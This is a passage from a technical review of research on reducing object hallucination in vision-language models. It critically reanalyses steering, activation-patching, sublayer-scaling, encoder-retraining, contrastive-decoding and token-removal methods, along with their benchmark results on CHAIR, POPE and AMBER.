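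Liu and colleagues' POPE results probably overstate the gain too. They report a rise in LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 79.8% to 86.5%, but the unchanged model averaged 83.8% with greedy decoding in the Nullu paper. Differences in the questions or prompts may explain some of the gap between the two baselines.

### Stronger steering, shorter answers

Ma and colleagues also examined how the strength of steering affects answers. Their method acts on the attention heads' query vectors. It calculates p, the average of the image tokens' key vectors, and moves the current query q towards it:

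new q = (1 − α)·q + α·w·p

Fixed steering keeps w constant, while adaptive steering calculates it from the cosine similarity between q and p, so steering is stronger when the query already points towards the image. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B with greedy decoding.

| Steering | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Object recall | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 10.0% | 74.1% | 404 |
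| Fixed, α = 0.05 | 51.6% | 9.5% | 74.1% | 351 |
| Fixed, α = 0.15 | 39.0% | 9.3% | 70.2% | 200 |
| Adaptive | 40.2% | 8.3% | 71.5% | 292 |

Strong fixed steering lowered CHAIRs, the share of answers that mention at least one object not in the image, by 17 points, but it also halved the length of answers. CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, hardly changed. Most of the drop in CHAIRs therefore came from the model naming fewer objects.

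Adaptive steering reached nearly the same CHAIRs with longer answers and a lower CHAIRi. It still shortened answers by more than a quarter, so a fair comparison would require cutting the unchanged model's answers to the same length.

The full method, AIMS, also steers towards the prompt and the text written so far. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it did no better than the version that uses only the image (CHAIRs 40.8%, CHAIRi 9.1%). It preserved MME scores much better than VTI did, but on Qwen3.5-9B recall fell from 74.1% to 67.1%. Fixed steering towards all three sources had a narrow usable range of α. At α = 0.1, it cut CHAIRs to 8.0% but also lowered F1 for the objects named from 74.1 to 56.9.

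Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) vary both the timing and the direction of steering in *Tell Models Where to Deviate*. Their method, DARES, compares the model's current attention map over the image with its map from when it processed the user's instruction. The discrepancy is one minus the cosine similarity of the two maps, measured in the first few layers. It tends to grow as a caption gets longer, and it is higher on average for hallucinated objects than for real ones.

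DARES steers only if the discrepancy exceeds a set fraction of its average so far, which is 70% for LLaVA-1.5. It builds a new direction d for each token and layer from the image information that the attention heads are currently gathering, and adds it to the attention output a:

new a = a + s·‖a‖·d

With the default s = 2.5, the added vector is 2.5 times as long as the attention output. A further step reduces the components of d that have the opposite sign to those of a. Hu and colleagues added these parts to LLaVA-1.5 one at a time and measured the effect on AMBER.

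| LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER | Hal | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 33.2% | 50.9% |
| Steering at every token | 6.5% | 17.4% |
| With opposing components reduced | 4.6% | 28.2% |
| Steering only when the discrepancy is high | 22.9% | 50.3% |

Constant steering greatly reduces hallucination, but the model then mentions only about a third as many of the objects in the image as before. Steering only at selected times restores almost all of the coverage and still lowers Hal by about ten points. This is a strong result for LLaVA-1.5, and DARES did about as well on LLaVA-NeXT, where Hal fell from 48.6% to 39.6% and Cover only from 62.3% to 61.7%.

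On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the trade-off returned, with Hal falling from 27.0% to 20.5% and Cover from 64.8% to 56.4%. DARES also has to be adjusted for each model. In Qwen2.5-VL's middle layers, discrepancy and hallucination have the opposite relation to the one in the other models Hu and colleagues analysed, so they use 100 examples to decide which way to steer.

### Does one direction capture the error?

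Nullu and VTI assume that hallucination lies along one or a few directions that are the same for every image and question. A later section describes a direct comparison of fixed directions with scaling down whole components, and another covers CEI and AFTER, two other methods that change hidden states. The studies in this section allow some checks of the assumption.

If the HalluSpace is specific to hallucination, removing it should reduce hallucination more than removing the same number of other directions. A good control would remove directions that separate two true descriptions written in different styles, because the true and false descriptions in the pairs used to find the HalluSpace also come from different writers. If removing those directions lowered CHAIRs as much, with recall and length unchanged, the HalluSpace would not be specific to hallucination. Yang and colleagues did not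 run such a test.

On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIRs was 20.2% with the first two directions removed, 15.2% with four, 17.8% with eight and 17.2% with sixteen. The first two account for more of the difference between true and false descriptions than any other two, yet removing them had almost no effect. The main difference between the hidden states of true and false descriptions is therefore not what makes the model hallucinate. The differences between the results for four, eight and sixteen directions are small enough to be due to chance.

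The pairs also differ from the error they are meant to represent. In the pairs, the model reads a false description written by GPT, but when it hallucinates, it produces the false word itself, possibly without representing it as false. The assumption that the pairs capture this error would be doubtful if hidden states just before the model's own hallucinations were no further along the direction than those just before correct words.

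Hallucinations also seem to have more than one cause. The masking experiments described earlier traced some to misread parts of the image and others to the language prior. A single direction could capture both kinds only if they look alike inside the model.

A direction for hallucination in general should work across tasks, but a vector meant to reduce hallucination in captions made LLaVA-1.5-7B much less accurate on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether objects are in an image. *SteerVLM* (Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several steering methods, including contrastive activation addition, which adds a vector to the model's hidden states. The vector was the average difference in activations between faithful and hallucinated captions for 1,000 images. Adding it lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 56.2%. Judging from the scores on the adversarial split, the model answered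 "yes" for about 94% of the absent objects.

Poorly chosen settings may have caused some of the damage, and other fixed vectors did less. But the best of them raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. Siyakumar and colleagues' method trains a small module, 0.14% of the model's size, to calculate a different correction for each token from the current hidden state and a pair of opposite prompts. It raised accuracy to 86.4%, a modest gain of 1.9 points. Because the module had not been trained on hallucination data, the gain suggests that a useful correction depends on the input.

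## Scaling down the layers that drive wrong answers in five models

Nullu and VTI act on particular directions within a model's hidden states. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares such fixes with a blunter one that scales down the whole output of selected sublayers. Each layer has two sublayers, its set of attention heads and its feed-forward network.

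The five models tested were Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, InternVL3-8B and InternVL3-14B. All are newer than LLaVA-1.5, and they differ in how the image reaches the language model. Llama-3.2-Vision, for example, receives the image through eight separate attention layers instead of as tokens in the text sequence.

### Activation patching

To find the relevant sublayers, Liu and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Their version takes three runs on the same image and question:

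- In the clean run, the model processes the image normally and the program stores the output of every sublayer.
- In the noised run, the program adds random noise to all the image tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the tokens themselves. This lowers accuracy to chance.
- The patched run repeats the noised run, but with one sublayer's output replaced by the stored one from the clean run.

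In each run, they measure how far the correct answer is ahead of the wrong one, and then calculate the sublayer's indirect effect:

Δ = logit(correct answer) − logit(wrong answer)

indirect effect = Δ(patched run) − Δ(noised run)

Suppose the model is asked whether there is a frisbee in the park photograph, and there is none. In the clean run, "no" leads "yes" by 4, and in the noised run the two are tied. If restoring the feed-forward network of layer 20 gives "no" a lead of 1, the indirect effect of that sublayer is 1, a quarter of the lead that the noise removed.

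Using noise is a weakness. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared it with swapping a key word for a similar one, such as "Eiffel Tower" for "Colosseum", and found that the two methods identified different components as important. In GPT-2 XL, noise made one group of feed-forward layers stand out two to five times as strongly as swapping did. In a smaller model, noise made a first-layer attention head look harmful, although the head helps with the task. They suspect that noise gives a model inputs unlike any it has seen, which disturbs the early layers most. They recommend swapping, which for images would mean using a similar picture with the object added or removed.

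### Two groups of sublayers

Liu and colleagues patched every sublayer on 1,000 samples from POPE's adversarial split. They compared each sublayer's indirect effect on questions where the model correctly denied an absent object with its effect on questions where the model wrongly answered "yes". They counted a sublayer as relevant if the difference was statistically significant and Cohen's d (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) was above 0.3 or below −0.3.

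Sublayers with a larger effect on correct answers form the "visual grounding pathway", and those with a larger effect on hallucinated answers form the "hallucination pathway". Depending on the model, the visual grounding pathway has 11 to 29 sublayers and the hallucination pathway has 6 to 30.

The sublayers in the "hallucination pathway" seem to push against whatever answer the model is about to give, although the name suggests that they push towards wrong answers. A positive indirect effect favours the correct answer. In the published averages, the effect of these sublayers was positive in four of the five models when the model hallucinated (0.01 to 0.22). It was negative on questions the model got right (−0.53 to −0.01). In a separate check that applied the logit lens after every layer, layers in the pathway also moved all five models towards the correct answer on hallucinated questions.

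The grounding pathway shows the reverse pattern, with an average effect that is positive on correct answers and negative on hallucinated ones in every model. Liu and colleagues call this a polarity flip and conclude that the language prior has taken over the representations that should carry visual evidence. But in a hallucinated sample, the clean run already favours the wrong answer, so restoring any sublayer that carries information from that run should move the model towards the same mistake. The method would therefore produce something close to this flip anyway. The question is also identical in the clean and noised runs, so whatever the patch restores depends on the image and not on the text alone.

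Liu and colleagues also restored each pathway as a whole. On average, the joint effect was only 32% of the sum of the absolute values of the individual effects, and they take this as evidence that the sublayers carry overlapping information. But cancellation could give the same figure, since both pathways contain positive and negative effects. For example, if one sublayer has an effect of +2, another has an effect of −1, and the two add up with no overlap, the joint effect is 1 and the sum of the absolute values is 3, a ratio of 33%.

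### Fewer false "yes" answers, more missed objects

To suppress the hallucination pathway, Liu and colleagues multiplied the output of its sublayers by a factor s each time the model ran:

new output = s × old output

They chose s from 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 using 100 POPE questions, and reported results on 400 other questions. The hallucination rate is the share of questions about absent objects that the model answers with "yes". It fell by between 40% and 76% in relative terms, while accuracy fell by at most 2 points.

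As with AllPath, the published figures also determine how many of the present objects the model missed:

missed objects = 2 × (1 − accuracy) − false "yes" answers

| Model | Sublayers damped | False "yes" | Missed objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | all 12, s = 0.25 | 8.4% → 4.0% | 15.2% → 21.6% | 88.2% → 87.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 10 of 30, s = 0.5 | 5.0% → 3.0% | 18.0% → 20.0% | 88.5% → 88.5% |
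| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | all 20, s = 0.5 | 18.4% → 4.4% | 12.0% → 26.4% | 84.8% → 84.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | all 6, s = 0.5 | 15.6% → 5.6% | 7.6% → 21.6% | 88.4% → 86.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | all 16, s = 0.5 | 15.5% → 9.0% | 8.5% → 15.5% | 88.0% → 87.8% |

In every model, missed objects rose at least as much as false "yes" answers fell, so accuracy barely changed. Llama-3.2-Vision had the largest drop in false "yes" answers, but it then missed more than a quarter of the objects in the images.

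A measure from signal detection theory, d′, helps to separate a shift towards "no" from better recognition:

d′ = z(present objects recognized) − z(false "yes" answers)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. If a model only raises its threshold for answering "yes", its d′ stays the same. For Llama-3.2-Vision, d′ rose from 2.08 to 2.34, the largest change of the five, but each value has a standard error of roughly 0.15. Both InternVL3 models got slightly worse (2.44 to 2.38 and 2.39 to 2.36). Most of the reported reduction therefore comes from a shift towards answering "no".

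The shift may come from how Liu and colleagues selected the sublayers. For an absent object, the correct answer is always "no" and the hallucinated answer is always "yes", so the correct and hallucinated samples differ in the word the model gave as well as in whether it was right. A search based on this contrast can find sublayers that influence the choice between "yes" and "no" in general. Adding questions about present objects, where the wrong answer is "no", would separate these sublayers from those that drive wrong answers.

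The test results for Qwen3-VL, Llama-3.2-Vision and InternVL3-8B probably also include the 100 questions used to choose s, because their percentages all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 500 questions, but not out of 400. This should not have inflated the gains by much, since there were only four values to choose from.

### Four answers in LLaVA-1.6

LLaVA-1.6 has the largest hallucination pathway, with 30 of the model's 64 sublayers. Halving the output of all 30 lowered the hallucination rate from 5.0% to 1.5%, but accuracy dropped by 9 points and the model missed almost 40% of the objects present. Liu and colleagues therefore ranked the sublayers by the size of Cohen's d and damped only the strongest. Damping the top ten worked best on the 100 tuning questions. It lowered the hallucination rate from 5.0% to 3.0% and left accuracy at 88.5%.

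About 200 of the 400 test questions concern absent objects, so the number of false "yes" answers fell from 10 to 6. This drop is not statistically significant under McNemar's exact test, which uses only the questions where the outcome changed. In the most favourable case, the fix corrected four answers and spoiled none. Four changes in the same direction would occur by chance with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%, well above the usual threshold of 5%. If the fix corrected five and spoiled one, the probability is 22%.

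False "yes" answers rose from 10 to 13 when only the top three or top five sublayers were damped. If these sublayers were the most responsible for hallucination, damping them should have helped. The rise of three answers could be chance, as could a fall of four.

Errors in the benchmark's labels are about as large as the gain. According to *RePOPE*, 2.2% of the objects that the adversarial split lists as absent are visible, and another 7.3% are ambiguous. In 200 questions, that would be about 4 wrong labels and 15 doubtful ones. *RePOPE* also reports that the same LLaVA model wrongly answered "yes" to 258 of 1,500 questions, or 17%, on the full adversarial split. Liu and colleagues' baseline was much lower, at 5.0%, but the sample they used to find the sublayers had a hallucination rate of 13.4%. A different prompt could explain why their baseline is lower than the rate in *RePOPE*, but not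 why their two samples differ. The model in the suppression test was already biased against answering "yes", which left little hallucination to remove.

### Random sublayers and the grounding pathway

Liu and colleagues ran the random-component control on three models, damping the same number of sublayers by the same factor. They used five random draws per model, while the attention-head studies used one. The table shows the change in hallucination rate, in percentage points, for this control and the other methods they tried.

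| Model | Random sublayers | Mean-difference projection | Probe-based steering | Scaling the hallucination pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.1 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −4.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | not tested | not tested | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | +7.2 | +1.0 | −7.0 | −14.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | +0.7 | +1.5 | −11.0 | −10.0 |
| InternVL3-14B | not tested | not tested | −0.5 | −6.5 |

Damping random sublayers raised hallucination on average in all three models, so the choice of sublayers matters in these models. This control rules out the possibility that damping any sublayers makes the models say "no" more often, but the selected sublayers might still govern a general tendency to say "yes". Testing that would require another baseline, which lowers the "yes" logit by a fixed amount chosen so that both methods give the same number of false "yes" answers, and then comparing how many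 objects each method misses.

In the second control, Liu and colleagues disabled the grounding pathway completely (s = 0). Accuracy fell to chance (50% or 51%) in every model. Four of the models gave no false "yes" answers, apparently because they answered "no" to everything. Liu and colleagues describe the two results as a double dissociation, meaning that each pathway has its own function.

But they shut the grounding pathway down entirely and only turned the hallucination pathway down to a half or a quarter. When they halved the grounding pathway's output instead, the contrast between the two pathways was much weaker. On the 100 tuning questions, InternVL3-14B's hallucination rate fell from 20% to 8% and its accuracy rose from 87% to 89%. That is a larger relative reduction in hallucination than the model showed when they turned down its hallucination pathway. The 8% is only 4 of 50 questions,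 so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain, but the result is hard to reconcile with the two pathways having cleanly separate roles.

A successful intervention at a suggested location also doesn't show that the location was necessary or better than others, a point *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes about language models. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, found an example in vision-language models. They used pictures such as a blue banana, for which a model might answer "yellow", and located the layer where the visible colour overtakes the expected one. In InternVL2, steering at that layer improved accuracy by at most 0.3 points, while steering at layer 3, long before the decision becomes visible, improved it by up to 3.8 points.

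### Fixed directions against scaling

Liu and colleagues used two fixed-direction methods to test whether a single direction can represent hallucination. One of them, mean-difference projection, works like the projection in the previous section, using the average difference in activations between hallucinated and correct answers as the direction. It did not lower hallucination in any of the three models they tried.

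Probe-based steering is an adaptation of inference-time intervention (ITI), a method for making language models more truthful. For each attention head, the researchers trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from the head's activations whether the model was about to hallucinate. They then added the direction the probe had learned, w, to the output of the heads with the most accurate probes:

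new head output = old head output + α·σ·w

Here σ is the standard deviation of the activations along w, and α sets the strength and sign. Probe-based steering lowered the hallucination rate in all five models, by 4.1 points on average, compared with 7.4 for scaling. On InternVL3-8B, however, it did slightly better than scaling and lowered accuracy by 1 point instead of 2.

The probes were reasonably good, with an average accuracy of 62% to 67% and at least 82.5% for the best head in each model. But they too learned from questions where hallucinating meant saying "yes". On InternVL3-8B's 50 tuning questions about absent objects, the strongest setting one way produced 37 false "yes" answers and the strongest the other way produced 3, compared with 10 for the unchanged model. The second setting also reduced the number of present objects the model recognized from 47 of 50 to 39. The direction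 therefore largely shifts the model's answers between "yes" and "no".

Liu and colleagues explain the limited effect of these methods by the geometry of the activations. For each sublayer in the hallucination pathway, they subtracted the average activation for correct answers from each hallucinated one and applied singular value decomposition to the differences. The share of variance along the leading direction is:

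share = σ₁² / Σ σᵢ²

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. The share averaged between 45% in LLaVA-1.6 and 69% in InternVL3-8B. Capturing 90% of the variance took about 8 directions in InternVL3-8B and 32 in Llama-3.2-Vision. Liu and colleagues argue that a single direction can therefore reach only part of the hallucination signal, whereas scaling reaches all of it.

The variance is weak support for this argument, because activations also differ between images for reasons unrelated to hallucination. The same calculation on correctly answered questions would show how much of the variance is ordinary. A direction with little variance can also have a large effect on the answer. The difference in results between the two methods may partly reflect where each one acted, since probe-based steering chose from all the attention heads in the model, while scaling also changed feed-forward networks.

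### What carries over to other models and questions

Liu and colleagues report the same broad layout in all five models. Hallucination sublayers are mostly in the early layers and at the two ends of the network, and grounding sublayers in the middle and later layers. They compared four of the models statistically and found no significant difference in layout between any two. With so few sublayers per model, though, such a test could easily miss a real difference.

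The layers to scale down differ from model to model. When Liu and colleagues lined up the models by relative depth, the correlations between their layer-by-layer profiles ranged from −0.33 to 0.24. Even the two InternVL3 models had profiles no more alike than those of models from different families. The three strongest hallucination sublayers lie in the last tenth of Qwen3-VL but in the first third of InternVL3-14B. Anyone applying the fix to a new model would have to repeat the search, which took 2 to 18 hours per model on a high-end graphics processor.

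Because the layout recurs across different designs, Liu and colleagues suggest that it comes from training rather than architecture. *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026), however, studies models that turn an image into discrete codes, similar to text tokens, and traces a shared circuit in the early attention layers to both the architecture and pretraining on those codes. To isolate the cause, the researchers built models that differed in a single variable and controlled for the amount of computation. Liu and colleagues compared finished models that differ in many ways, so their evidence on the origin is weaker. Both findings could be right because they concern different kinds of model.

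Repeating the search on other data is a stronger test of whether a set of components is general. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, did this for attention heads that supply remembered facts, such as the usual colour of a strawberry when the picture shows a blue one. They patched between two prompts instead of adding noise. In the same LLaVA model that Liu and colleagues used, a search on a second dataset found 20 of the original 24 heads again. Switching off the heads from the second search changed 38% of the answers based on memory and 14% of those based on the image, but with only 21 examples, this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.227).

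Liu and colleagues tested the same sublayers and settings from POPE on AMBER's yes/no questions. The rate of false "yes" answers to existence questions fell by between 10% and 42% in four of the five models. For relations, it fell by between 36% and 47% in Qwen3-VL, Llama-3.2-Vision and InternVL3-8B. For attributes, it fell clearly only in Llama-3.2-Vision (by 23%) and InternVL3-8B (by 17%). Liu and colleagues conclude that hallucinated relations share a mechanism with hallucinated objects, and that hallucinated attributes largely do not. But two of the three models that improved on relations also improved on attributes, so the evidence for this difference comes mainly from Qwen3-VL.

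Liu and colleagues used only AMBER questions whose correct answer is "no", so a general shift towards "no" could produce all of these gains. They didn't measure how many true relations or attributes the models now deny. They also didn't test captioning, and Qian and colleagues found that models use different internal routes for yes/no questions and captions. Liu and colleagues describe scaling sublayers as a test of their explanation, not a method ready for use.

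In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose attention heads anew for each token instead of using a fixed set of components. They split each head's output into a part from the image and a part from the text, and use a gradient to estimate whether each part raises or lowers the score of the current answer. Where one part raises the score and the other lowers it, they damp the text part in the heads that depend most on text. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRs fell from 52.8% to 34.2% while object recall stayed about the same (77.3% and 77.8%) and captions became slightly longer, so omission does not explain the improvement.

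The explanation for it is less certain. In some of the selected heads, the text supports the current word against the image, as one would expect in a hallucination. In the others, the image supports the word and the text opposes it. Damping only the first kind gave a CHAIRs score of 34.7%, and damping only the second gave 35.2%. Damping the first kind should have worked much better if conflict with the image were the reason the method works. Cheng and colleagues also warn that their method may make a model more conservative and its descriptions less rich.

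## Repairing the vision encoder, the projector or the output layer

Some researchers study whole modules instead of attention heads or directions. They test the vision encoder, the projector and the language model separately, decide which one causes hallucination, and then retrain it or work around it. Six such studies from 2024 to 2026, most of them on LLaVA-1.5, reached different conclusions about which module is responsible.

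### One score, two verdicts

Two teams tested the CLIP encoder without a language model on POPE's random split and measured almost the same accuracy, but they interpreted it differently. Jing and colleagues considered their 83.33% poor and concluded that the encoder contributes to hallucination. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, considered their 83.01% high and blamed the language model.

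Jing and colleagues had CLIP choose between two sentences, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ren and colleagues instead used only the questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly, and judged whether CLIP detected the object from the similarity between the image and the phrase "A photo of a [object]". They argue that if CLIP is right where LLaVA is wrong, the language model must be at fault.

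The published precision p (83.71%) and recall r (98.33%) undermine this argument. If s is the share of questions about present objects, then:

accuracy = 1 − s + r·s·(2 − 1/p)

An accuracy of 83.01% gives s = 82%, so about four fifths of the errors that Ren and colleagues call hallucinations are objects that LLaVA missed rather than invented. On the remaining questions, where LLaVA wrongly answered that an object was present, CLIP also answered "yes" about 85% of the time. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 82%, almost as much as CLIP did. The test therefore doesn't provide evidence that CLIP had the information to prevent the actual object hallucinations.

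The pessimistic reading also has a problem, because LLaVA-13B answered 91.33% of the random split correctly using image vectors from the same encoder. Those vectors must contain more than the matching test shows. One likely reason for the gap is that both tests compare the image with the output of CLIP's text encoder, which LLaVA does not use. A mistake could come from the text encoder.

Jing and colleagues ruled out the language model as the source of hallucination because it answered POPE questions almost perfectly from a written list of objects. It did less well on attributes and relations. Given a correct written description instead of the picture, the language model from LLaVA-7B answered 68.3% of attribute questions and 63.2% of relation questions correctly. With the picture, LLaVA-7B scored 64.7% and 67.6%, so it did worse on relations with the text than with the picture. The original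 Vicuna-7B, before LLaVA's visual training, scored 79.5% on relations from the same text. The language model can reliably find an object's name in a list, but the 7B version makes many mistakes on harder questions even when the text it is given is correct.

### Retraining the encoder

The argument that CLIP contributes to hallucination dates back to *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave CLIP images, each with one correct caption and 27 false ones. GPT-4 had written the false captions, mostly by adding mentions of absent objects or removing mentions of present ones. The version of CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 ranked the correct caption first for only 23.3% of the images, where chance is 3.6%.

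Liu and colleagues then trained CLIP further on 16,000 images with captions of this kind, using a loss that penalizes similarity between an image and its false captions. CLIP's score rose to 88.8%, and it reached about 60% with just 160 images. So few images can hardly have improved the encoder's vision much, so CLIP may partly have learned to recognize captions that GPT-4 had edited.

To test whether this helps a vision-language model, they trained LLaVA-1.5 from scratch with the improved encoder. CHAIRs fell by only 1.4 points, both with full training of the language model (56.4% to 55.0%) and with a LoRA adapter (58.2% to 56.8%). That is far smaller than the 65-point improvement in the encoder's own test. Object recall and caption length barely changed, so the comparison is fair. On AMBER, full training reduced the share of answers with a hallucination from 35.4% to 31.7%, while Cover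 fell from 52.2% to 50.9%.

The effect on yes/no questions was larger. Liu and colleagues extended POPE to the image collections Flickr30K and NoCaps. NoCaps includes objects that COCO does not label. The table shows the LoRA versions, with the rate of false "yes" answers and d′ calculated from the published scores. A higher d′ means the model better separates present objects from absent ones.

| Images | Present objects recognized | False "yes" answers | d′ |
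|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 92.5% → 86.9% | 21% → 10% | 2.2 → 2.4 |
| Flickr30K | 96.9% → 85.7% | 48% → 20% | 1.9 → 1.9 |
| NoCaps | 92.3% → 84.9% | 39% → 20% | 1.7 → 1.9 |

False "yes" answers fell by half or more, but the model also missed more objects. Most of the change came from the model answering "no" more often, though it also got slightly better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones on two of the three collections.

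Jing and colleagues used nearly the same recipe for their encoder fix. The retrained encoder raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points on the three POPE splits. Each split has 3,000 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 points. Accuracy rose more on attribute questions, from 64.7% to 67.7%, but fell slightly on relation questions.

Their other fix kept the original encoder and added new training examples for the language model, in which it had to describe marked regions of an image. This raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4 points on POPE, from 64.7% to 69.0% on attributes and from 67.6% to 69.8% on relations. More detailed training data therefore helped at least as much on attributes as a repaired encoder did. The encoder fix also used new data, so its gain does not show that the encoder was the weak point. Both fixes keep LLaVA's design and change only what its parts have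 learned. (A later section covers switching to a different encoder.)

### The projector and an outside detector

Jing and colleagues suspected the projector because its output vectors hardly resemble the word vectors of matching captions. They added a training loss that pulls the two together and tried three versions. The best version trains the projector on this loss for 12 minutes before LLaVA's normal training, which takes about 30 hours. It uses no additional images, so new data cannot explain its effect.

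Accuracy rose by 1.1 points on POPE's random split and 0.7 on the popular split, but fell by 0.6 on the adversarial split. Scores for relations rose by 2.0 points, while scores for attributes fell by 0.4. The change had a much clearer effect on questions that require world knowledge, such as the names of people and famous buildings, where accuracy on one task rose from 78.4% to 83.9%. Closer alignment did little to reduce invented objects, and Jing and colleagues conclude that object hallucination may not be directly related to alignment.

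In *From Pixels to Tokens*, Shang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion using MiniGPT-v2. They attached the final stage of a trained object detector to the vision encoder and compared the detected objects with MiniGPT-v2's answers to 3,000 POPE questions.

| | Model's answer correct | Model's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection correct | 2,396 | 308 |
| Detection wrong | 105 | 191 |

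Shang and colleagues report that the detector was correct in 74.6% of hallucinations, which they attribute to the projector failing to pass on what the encoder had captured. But they count every disagreement between the detector and the model as a hallucination, which includes 105 questions the model answered correctly and excludes 191 that both got wrong. The detector was right on 308 of the model's 499 wrong answers, or 62%.

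This is still good evidence that the encoder often captures an object that the model then gets wrong. But it doesn't show that the projector is at fault, because the experiment compares the encoder's output with the final answer, and both the projector and the language model lie in between. A detector is also a large network trained separately to find objects, so it may extract information that a small projector could not be expected to make explicit.

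Shang and colleagues supply the missing information as text by adding the detector's list of objects and positions to the prompt. This alone raised MiniGPT-v2's accuracy from 83.3% to 88.8%. Their full method, PATCH, also places 20 trainable vectors between the image tokens and the list. They trained only these vectors, about 80,000 numbers in total, on POPE questions about another image collection. Accuracy rose to 90.0%, so the list accounts for 5.5 of the 6.7 points gained and training for the rest.

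PATCH raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.2% and MiniGPT-4's from 57.7% to 88.1%. The three models started far apart but finished within about two points of each other, close to the detector's own accuracy of 90.1% in the earlier test. They have probably learned to read the answer from the list. PATCH leaves the original weights unchanged but adds an object detector, so its gain is weak evidence about whether the projector can be repaired.

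### Subtracting the language prior

Ren and colleagues also compared LLaVA-1.5's word probabilities with and without the image. The two distributions were closer when the answer was wrong. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, averaged 0.46 for wrong answers and 1.20 for correct ones. Ren and colleagues conclude that the language prior dominates when the model hallucinates. But the distributions would also be close if the encoder had supplied only weak evidence, so the comparison doesn't show whether the prior was strong or the image signal was weak.

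Their fix, NoLan, is a form of contrastive decoding. Like PAI's second step, it compares runs with and without the image, here using their logits:

new logit = logit with image + α·(logit with image − logit without image)

The basic version sets α = 1. A version called NoLan-Plus increases α when the two distributions are similar:

α = 0.8·(tanh(1/γ) + 1)

Here γ is the average of the divergences in both directions. In practice α varies little. It would be about 1.59 at the average divergence published for wrong answers and about 1.45 at the average for correct ones.

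On the COCO version of POPE, NoLan-Plus raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.1% on the random split, from 81.9% to 85.8% on the popular split and from 79.0% to 83.8% on the adversarial split. NoLan-Plus requires no training and leaves the architecture and weights unchanged, so extra data cannot explain the gains.

The decoding rule could explain NoLan's improvement. The baseline samples its answers at random, and NoLan makes sampling less random even when the language prior is neutral. Suppose "no" leads "yes" by 1 logit with the image, and the two are tied without it. Ordinary sampling then picks "yes" 27% of the time. NoLan with α = 1 doubles the lead to 2, which cuts this to 12%, although "no" was already the more likely answer. Greedy decoding would pick "no" every time in both cases. LLaVA-1.5's answers without the image were close to neutral overall, with "yes" about 48% of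 the time and an accuracy of 47.6%.

The pattern of improvement fits this explanation, since less random sampling would reduce both false "yes" answers and missed objects. On the random split, false "yes" answers fell from about 6% to 2%, and missed objects fell from 27% to 24%. Jing and colleagues measured 87.4%, 86.6% and 85.1% for the unaltered LLaVA-1.5-7B, slightly better than NoLan-Plus on every split. But other groups have reported lower greedy baselines, so some of NoLan's gain may be real.

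Another result suggests that the subtraction does more than reduce randomness. With an unusually worded question, the sampled baseline scored 58.1% on the adversarial split, while NoLan-Plus scored 83.7%, about the same as with the usual wording. If the wording pushes the model towards one answer, the text-only run has the same bias, and subtracting that run cancels it. This would be a useful correction, but a bias caused by a question's wording differs from an expectation that forks accompany plates. The next section compares contrastive decoding with simpler controls.

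### Removing misleading image tokens

Che, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EAZY*, looked for the cause of hallucination in the image tokens. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a fruit stand and mentioned apples and oranges that were not there. The logit lens decoded three image tokens from a papaya as "apple" and "orange". When the researchers set those three tokens to zero, the apples and oranges disappeared from the description, and the model mentioned the kiwis it had overlooked.

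EAZY automates this in three runs of the model:

- The model writes a caption, and the program finds the five image tokens that each object word attends to most in layer 15.
- The program sets all of these tokens to zero, and the model writes a new caption. Objects that disappear count as hallucinated.
- The program restores the image, removes only the tokens linked to the hallucinated objects, and the model writes the final caption.

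As mentioned earlier, this removes only about nine image tokens on average in LLaVA-1.5. There is no training and no change of architecture.

Compared with greedy decoding, EAZY lowered CHAIRs from 49.6% to 38.8% on LLaVA-1.5, from 55.8% to 26.6% on Shikra and from 32.8% to 26.8% on LLaVA-NeXT, with a cap of 512 tokens. The comparison does not include object recall or caption length. In a separate test on 200 images chosen because LLaVA reliably hallucinates on them, removing the eight most-attended tokens for each object eliminated about 80% of the hallucinated objects but also 10% of the real ones.

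This difference arises because a real bench covers dozens of patches, so the model can still recognize it without eight of them, while a hallucinated apple may come from only a few ambiguous ones. The real objects that EAZY removed by mistake tended to be small or at the edge of the picture. In effect, EAZY tests how much of the image supports an object, which is a reasonable way to detect hallucinations but will also discard small real objects.

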